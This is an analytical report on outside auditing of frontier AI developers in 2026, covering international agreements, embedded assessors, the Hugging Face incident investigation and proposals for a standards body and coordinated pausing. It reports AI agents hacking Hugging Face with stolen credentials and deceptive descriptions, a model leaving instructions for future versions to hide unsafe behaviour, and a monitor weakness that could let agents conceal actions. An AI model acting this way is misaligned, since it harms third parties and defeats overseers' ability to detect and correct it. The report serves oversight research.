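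Working with other countries also offers some protection. The third exercise went ahead without the United States, and no single government could have suppressed its results. This protection depends on several institutes being able to run the models, which is another reason to spread that work among more of them. It is much weaker for unreleased models, because a developer may give access to only one or two governments.

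### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

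The companies that build advanced models promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to create a common framework for assessing risks, drawing on the international network's work. The framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. This could make it much easier to compare developers, which METR avoided doing in its report on four companies.

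BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Britain and Japan did not sign either, although their leaders took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary. Britain did offer its institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The missing signatures matter because none of the four countries that led the network's exercises (Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States) signed the agreement. Of the six governments that signed, only Canada and France are members of the network in their own right.

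The call remains open to new signatories, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties for breaking a promise. The published accounts of the call also do not specify who would choose the independent experts, who would pay them or who would decide which results are too sensitive to publish. A developer could therefore hire and pay its own assessor, withhold the worst findings as sensitive, and still claim to have kept its promise.

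## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

Six weeks before the Paris call, several American companies had promised to bring in outside assessors, but their promise left many of the same questions open. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about keeping the most advanced models under control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

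Each company committed to four things. It would monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and would stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and so would an outside assessor. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems.

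The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment that each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to break the rules, because a stricter one would slow the agents down. An assessor who finds that it catches half can truthfully report that it operates as intended, although the other half go unnoticed. A good assessor would also criticise the design, but the wording does not require the company to ask for that.

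The Accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The four commitments also contain no deadline, no duty to publish and no rule on who pays. The assessor's report goes to the board of the company that hired the assessor. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and the text acknowledges that governments might one day turn the commitments into law.

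The companies therefore have the same duty, but they do not share an assessor, a set of tests or the costs. This makes it easy to start, because no company has to wait for its rivals or show them anything confidential. OpenAI announced its first agreements under the Accord within seven weeks. Each company can also choose the assessor and the terms that suit it best.

### Why assessors wanted to work inside the companies

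Developers had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints going back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested how well the model could work alone, scheme, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

Most of these tests came shortly before launch, and an assessor who sees only the finished model may not be able to tell why it behaves well. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. A model might pass because its developer trained it to do well on that test. An assessor could discover this from the training records but probably not from the model's answers.

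In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, as Reuters reported. Both promises went well beyond the Accord. By then, OpenAI had tried a version of the arrangement under difficult conditions.

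### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

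OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from its last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already published as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question could have helped OpenAI by shifting blame from its models to the test, but it was reasonable because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible.

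More importantly, the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, although METR's earlier guide had included both. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

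#### Two days become six

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. The investigators wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they said the data were still incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again for 15 and 16 August, and only then gave them 1,196 transcripts covering nearly all the agents that had used a shared message board during the incident. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, as the two sets partly overlapped.

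OpenAI had selected the first transcripts from agents that showed signs of an intrusion. The investigators could not use them to estimate what share of all the agents joined in, because this selection left out most of those that did not. The investigators had also misunderstood one recurring word, which they took to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned from later material that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity.

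The assessors also checked whether the new set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of it. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was not wholly independent, but it would have shown if many of the messages had no matching transcript. An assessor could use the same method at another company.

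The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps. But they had no reported right to return. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have had to base their account on the first 285 transcripts or publish nothing.

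#### Redactions and changes of emphasis

The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they did so. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the exceptions noted in the text.

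OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. Wijk and colleagues say that after OpenAI commented on the draft, they corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The first-page statement covers only missing information, so readers cannot learn from it how the investigators revised the emphasis or tone. Some of those changes may have made the report fairer, since a company can often correct an outsider's misunderstandings. An assessor could make such changes easier to judge by listing the main ones, with the company's reason for requesting each.

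#### Using the company's model to study the company's agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read in six days. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the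 team, later wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using one of the models under investigation to read the evidence. They did not catch it lying in its analysis but could not rule out that it had. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict but would have exposed OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's software. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers might have been a better choice for a second reading, if it was capable enough.

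METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. That amount is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire audit that relies heavily on company documents. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators had no fee to lose, but they could not have finished in the time available without the company's help.

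#### Different terms in the same weeks

METR and Redwood had another assignment at OpenAI during the same period. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used stayed in the building.

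The researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from that summary. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, which the same two organisations worked on at OpenAI during the same weeks, they could tell the public whether important information was missing.

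### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. The work focuses on how models behave during training and inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, checkpoints and training records; approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
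| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside models during training | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Not reported | Approved models, documents and researchers | Findings, after redaction |

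Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards its successes. METR can decide for itself what to look for within the chosen run and has provisionally agreed to do another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that an assessor would ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

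Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers, who can use them to correct problems. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to lending a developer expertise than to confirming its claims. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may still do more for safety than a formal audit would, especially if Goodfire can find a fault while OpenAI can still change the training.

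#### Payment and conflicts of interest

Press accounts of the agreements do not mention fees, which METR would not accept anyway. OpenAI will supply Apollo with tools and computing power. Six people working for four months is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three Hugging Face investigators. If OpenAI pays the six salaries, Apollo depends on its client. If donors pay them, they are again covering the cost of examining a very rich company.

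The same accounts mention no common rule on conflicts of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to a company it assesses has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that company.

Apollo may have a conflict of interest. It helped OpenAI design tests for scheming, including those OpenAI used on Anthropic's models in 2025, and must now judge whether strong tests lead OpenAI's models to work against the company. If those strong tests include any that Apollo helped design, it will be assessing its own work. Financial auditors have rules against this, but similar rules would be hard to apply in AI because so few organisations have the necessary skills. Apollo could instead let METR or Transluce assess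 the tests it helped design.

### How Apollo's terms would work

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim is open to question because OpenAI has already reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

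The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods as well as to these claims. Within those limits, Apollo can examine relevant code and data, see which behaviour OpenAI's training rewarded, and query checkpoints from different stages of training to look for when an unwanted behaviour began. Apollo might never see the behaviour if it appeared in a model or period outside the agreement.

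OpenAI may withhold material if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a training record can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. OpenAI could honestly withhold such a record to protect intellectual property while also wanting to avoid embarrassment.

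The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for concealing its mistakes. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct, or if Apollo establishes the fact independently, perhaps from the training records.

Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can do the same for redactions, including redactions of the evidence behind a conclusion. In the engineer's case, Apollo might write that it could not confirm the claim about training because OpenAI had declined to attest to relevant information. Readers would then know not to treat the claim as proven, even though they would not learn about the training run.

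This right is probably the best feature of the agreement. It somewhat discourages secrecy, because a company that withholds too much will end up with a report full of stated gaps. The right is less useful if Apollo hesitates to use it, and Apollo has a reason to describe gaps mildly because it hopes for wider access next time. Apollo can complain in its report but cannot make OpenAI release the evidence, and no published account of the agreement describes an outside referee for disputes between them over what is confidential.

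### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic proposed embedded assessment first, but less is known about its terms. In September it chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded assessor. Anthropic said at the time that it was still working out what assessors could see and how they would report their findings.

Anthropic told Reuters that assessors it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how Anthropic's models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could prevent it from publishing a report.

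Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with a new assessor, which might reveal a trade secret by accident. But the rule gives Anthropic the most control over assessors that have had the least time to prove their independence. A new firm also has to earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish freely, and the safest way to do that might be to write a report that Anthropic likes. Anthropic could avoid this problem by requiring its approval only for confidential details from the start.

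Accenture's size probably makes Faculty less dependent on any single contract than a small non-profit would be. But a large consulting company may also have other business with AI developers, which it would need to disclose. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that assessors are useful only if people can trust what they report.

METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic gives a better idea of what an established assessor can do there. METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

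### The dispute over access and publication

In September, before most of these agreements existed, assessors published a letter of minimum conditions that asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

The request for protection from retaliation addresses assessors' fear of losing access, which would remain even if they could publish without limits. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

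#### Who controls the report

On 5 October, less than a month after their public promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some assessors appeared to have changed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

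Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions with assessors. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The talks were private and Reuters' sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know exactly what either company asked for. The agreements are better evidence. OpenAI held a right of approval over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, and in the summer's monitoring pilot it did not let the assessors disclose redactions independently. Apollo's terms in November were clearly better than either. They match what OpenAI told Reuters, but they fall short of full editorial independence because OpenAI can still remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

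#### Who counts as an employee

Critics of the November announcement focused on Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Any conversations were limited to approved employees, and none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so they had less access than an employee normally would.

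She thinks free conversation matters because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. An assessor who does not know that a worrying experiment took place cannot ask for its records. Internal messages would help for the same reason, but they also contain personal matters, legal advice and business plans unrelated to safety. A reasonable compromise might be to let assessors search messages on agreed subjects after somebody outside the safety teams removes private material.

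OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer in that position could not report a problem confidentially, because OpenAI would learn of the contact first, so some of the people with the most useful information might keep quiet.

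Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can also approve the members of several assessment teams and has given different assessors very different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomed the work and called the four assessors good choices, but he too concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise.

#### The dismissed employees

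The argument became more bitter after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded assessment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

These statements do not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Boise State Public Radio quotes Korbak and OpenAI on the assessment programme but gives no reason from the company for the dismissals. An employee can be right about the programme and still have been dismissed for another reason. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make OpenAI's remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor, particularly if the company has to know about the conversation.

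#### The companies' reasons for restricting access

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards yet existed for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

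A company has more reason to fear that an assessor will carry secrets to a rival when the assessor spends four months inside it. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Each precaution has a drawback. Staff may speak less freely when a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would protect their secrets. But if it applied to whole organisations and not just to individuals, it would remove one of the main advantages of a common assessor, which is the ability to notice that two developers have the same problem. A narrower rule could bar individuals from working at both companies while allowing their organisation to compare the findings that both companies had cleared for release.

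Developers may also worry about publication because a frank report by an embedded assessor could give evidence to a plaintiff. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. OpenAI's concern for trade secrets may still be sincere, but readers should be cautious when a company alone decides what counts as a trade secret.

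### Can separate contracts produce comparable findings?

A customer or regulator would like to know whether one company controls its agents better than another. Under the Accord, each company might have an assessor's report, but the reports could still be impossible to compare.

Suppose agents at two companies each commit 20 serious breaches in a month. The first company gives its assessor every transcript, and the assessor finds 16 of the 20. The second provides a selection that includes only five of the breaches, and an equally skilled assessor finds four. The reports would make the more open company look four times as dangerous. Readers could correct for this by multiplying the second company's count by four if the selection were a random quarter of its transcripts, but not if the company chose which transcripts to provide and did not explain how.

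This gives companies a reason to show assessors fewer records. Reports could reduce the problem by stating how much of the relevant activity the assessor saw and who chose that portion, as Wijk and colleagues did.

The wording of the question matters just as much, because one assessor might count any agent that ignores an instruction, while another counts only an agent that also tries to conceal it. OpenAI's four assessors are studying different subjects, which is sensible for a company that wants several kinds of scrutiny, but Faculty's report on Anthropic may not match any of theirs.

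The report on four companies came closer to a fair basis for comparison because METR took every company through the same stages, though METR chose not to rank them. Using one assessor makes it possible to compare companies, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish a comparison.

Separate contracts could achieve part of this if the companies agreed on a few common terms. They could ask their assessors to examine the same claims over the same month, use the same definition of a serious incident and state what share of the transcripts they had seen. Apollo's four claims would be a reasonable starting point, and its right to explain missing evidence would help readers compare the gaps. Accrediting the assessors could show that they were competent, but would not give them equal access. The companies could reasonably negotiate these terms at the regular meetings promised in the Accord, but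 companies that write the rules for their own assessments may settle for whatever the most reluctant of them will accept.

METR is currently the most likely source of a comparison, since it has recently worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its autumn report on Anthropic covered how much AI was speeding up research there, while its new work at OpenAI is about misbehaviour in one training run. Readers of both reports still could not tell which company has its agents under better control.

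## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the idea of a mutual auditor

A developer that hires its own assessor also decides alone how to respond to a bad report. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*. In one version, rival developers would hire the same auditor and agree beforehand to stop work if it found something dangerous. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning a looser arrangement, a permanent body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set common rules for testing.

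### How a mutual auditor would work

As Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. An assessor tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and develop safeguards against it.
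5. Work resumes once the model meets safety thresholds defined in advance.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions. In the loosest, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In a stricter one, the companies sign an agreement with one another. In the mutual-auditor version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In the strictest, the law requires testing and pausing.

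The case for pausing together is that a company that pauses alone mostly loses its lead to a competitor. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A mutual auditor could adjudicate without the companies having to open their records to one another.

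Alaga and Schuett considered their scheme promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

### Why developers would contest the findings

The outside evaluations of 2025 and 2026 seldom obliged a company to do anything, so their findings were fairly easy to accept. A mutual auditor's findings would cost companies much more. Suppose each of five companies loses $300 million for every month of delay, and the auditor finds that one company's model gives dangerous help with toxins. If that company only has to consider the finding, it might spend $5 million on better filters and carry on. If the finding stops all five for a month, they lose $1.5 billion in total. All five then have a strong reason to argue that the auditor misread the results, although nobody has found anything wrong with the other four companies' models.

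A developer could dispute a pause by arguing that the test measured general knowledge of chemistry, that the auditor set the threshold too low, or that its own model was not similar enough to the failed one to need a pause. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a critique of the scheme, points out that no accepted measure of similarity between models exists, and considers this probably the largest obstacle apart from the quality of the tests. A developer whose model counted as different could gain from a rival's failure, because it could keep working while the others waited.

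The critic also expects developers to sue the auditor over why a pause began and what should end it. An auditor that might have to pay for a client's lost profits has good reason not to call a pause. The critic admits to having no legal qualifications. A careful contract could limit the auditor's liability, but a lawsuit can be expensive even if the auditor wins.

Mistakes would also do more damage. Suppose the auditor tests 20 safe models a year from the five companies and wrongly fails 5 percent of them. It would raise one false alarm a year on average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 64 percent. Under the mutual scheme, this could mean about five needless pauses a year instead of one, because a failure could stop all five companies rather than only the one that built the model. Knowing this, the auditor would probably ask for stronger evidence before declaring a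 failure, and so miss more real dangers.

One way to reduce the pressure would be to have the auditor report its findings and a separate panel decide whether to pause. The developers would then direct much of their lobbying at the panel. They would still have a motive to dispute the evidence, but the people collecting it would not also be responsible for the financial cost of a pause.

The critic also doubts that developers would all stay with one auditor. Auditing is profitable, and large accounting firms are used to building teams for new technical markets. A developer would look for a firm reputable enough to reassure outsiders but lax enough to be swayed by the developer's opinion. Once there were several auditors, they would have to agree on when to call a pause, and they might compete for clients by being lenient.

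By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were using several assessors, although METR had worked with both. The contracts show that developers like to choose their own assessors, but not that they choose lenient ones, because none of the contracts is known to include a duty to pause.

A company could also appear to pause while still supplying a dangerous model to a few private customers. The critic raises this against the versions without an auditor, in which the public and rival companies would have to notice the breach. An auditor who could see the developer's records would be more likely to catch it. The critic is no more hopeful about contractual penalties between rivals, expecting companies to drop them quietly after the first disagreement, but has more hope for an industry body that could suspend or expel its members.

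### The plan for a Standards Authority

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could become a mutual auditor, though nobody has announced that it would have the powers of one. The idea for SAFA came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

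Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

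Both accounts rely on The Information, which cited unnamed sources. OpenAI has publicly confirmed only that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The body's name and most of what follows about its design are therefore less certain than that talks took place.

According to 李, SAFA's main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they had already made, and certify independent auditors. These are sensible things to standardise. If one company reports every attempt by an agent to break out of its test environment and another reports only the successful ones, the first will look more dangerous even if its agents behave better.

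The working group had discussed several people for the leadership, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes would be advising a body that might certify METR, and Christiano would be helping to set rules for a company whose foundation he helps to govern. Because so few experts are available, SAFA might have to accept some such conflicts, but it could exclude the people concerned from decisions about their own organisations.

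By early December 2026 no established news organisation had confirmed a launch. By then Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work and become chair of Google DeepMind, though he said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The companies may still meet their early 2027 target.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so their assessors will probably be at work before SAFA can certify anyone.

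#### Whether SAFA should test models itself

Testing was central to Hassabis's original proposal, but the working group had not decided whether SAFA should do any. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, already did some testing. Some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add to the tests CAISI already ran. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

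If SAFA had its own testers, it could give every developer the same examination, and none could pick the most agreeable assessor. It could also afford equipment that a small non-profit could not. But SAFA would then compete with the assessors it was supposed to certify, and it would be judging the companies that funded it. If SAFA only wrote standards, it would cost less and leave room for assessors to disagree, but developers would still choose who examined them.

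As a middle course, SAFA could write the test procedures and repeat a random sample of the assessors' work. Assessors would have less reason to be lenient if they did not know which results SAFA would check. This approach would need far fewer testers, although SAFA would still need the developers' permission to see unreleased models.

#### Who would be covered

SAFA would set capability benchmarks to decide which models needed an assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The rules for membership were still undecided.

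A capability threshold is fairer than a list of companies, but somebody has to measure the capability first. If developers run the benchmarks themselves, a company near the threshold could put little effort into getting the best performance from its model and report a score just below the cutoff. SAFA would need at least a cheap screening test, run by SAFA or an outside assessor, for every model that could plausibly meet the threshold.

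### How the plan compares with FINRA

The companies have taken as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Its money comes mainly from charges on the firms, based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume. Fines bring in a smaller amount.

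FINRA depends heavily on the government, though it is often called a self-regulator. By law, a firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. More of its governors come from outside the industry than from inside it.

Compulsory membership makes industry funding tolerable. A brokerage that resents an inspection cannot stop paying and stay in business. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it would survive the loss of almost any one of them. If SAFA began with three members paying equal shares, one resignation would cut its income by a third and could force it to dismiss staff.

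Without a law, SAFA also could not do much to a company that broke its rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses the right to deal with the public, but a developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models. It would suffer some embarrassment and might lose a few cautious customers. Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

One possible substitute is enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish companies that publicly made the Accord's commitments and then failed to keep them. The same reasoning could apply to a public promise to follow SAFA's standards. The risk of punishment would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

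Besides punishing members, government oversight would let someone outside the industry reject a rule that was too weak or hear a complaint from a smaller competitor. Without that oversight, nobody above SAFA's founders could require a test they agreed was unnecessary. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, also objected to letting developers police themselves, calling it "no substitute for hard law". He told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. That pace is also the best argument for an industry body, which could revise a test much faster than Congress could amend a law.

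According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations without solving the problem. The Forum already shares information and writes guidance for developers, and SAFA would need real power over its members to add much to that.

### Levels of assurance and conditions for independence

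A standards body would have to say how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this. A higher level means the auditor took less on trust, not that the company is safer, so a company could fail even a very thorough audit.

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor reads everything its agents write. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole, so it might read the monitor's code and compare the monitor's records with what the agents did. At the fourth and highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception, such as records that the company had prepared to mislead it. Brundage and colleagues do not think the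 third or fourth level is feasible yet.

They describe the first level as the best of existing practice in January 2026. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. METR's assessment of four companies had some features of the second level, though METR still had to take some of the companies' statements on trust.

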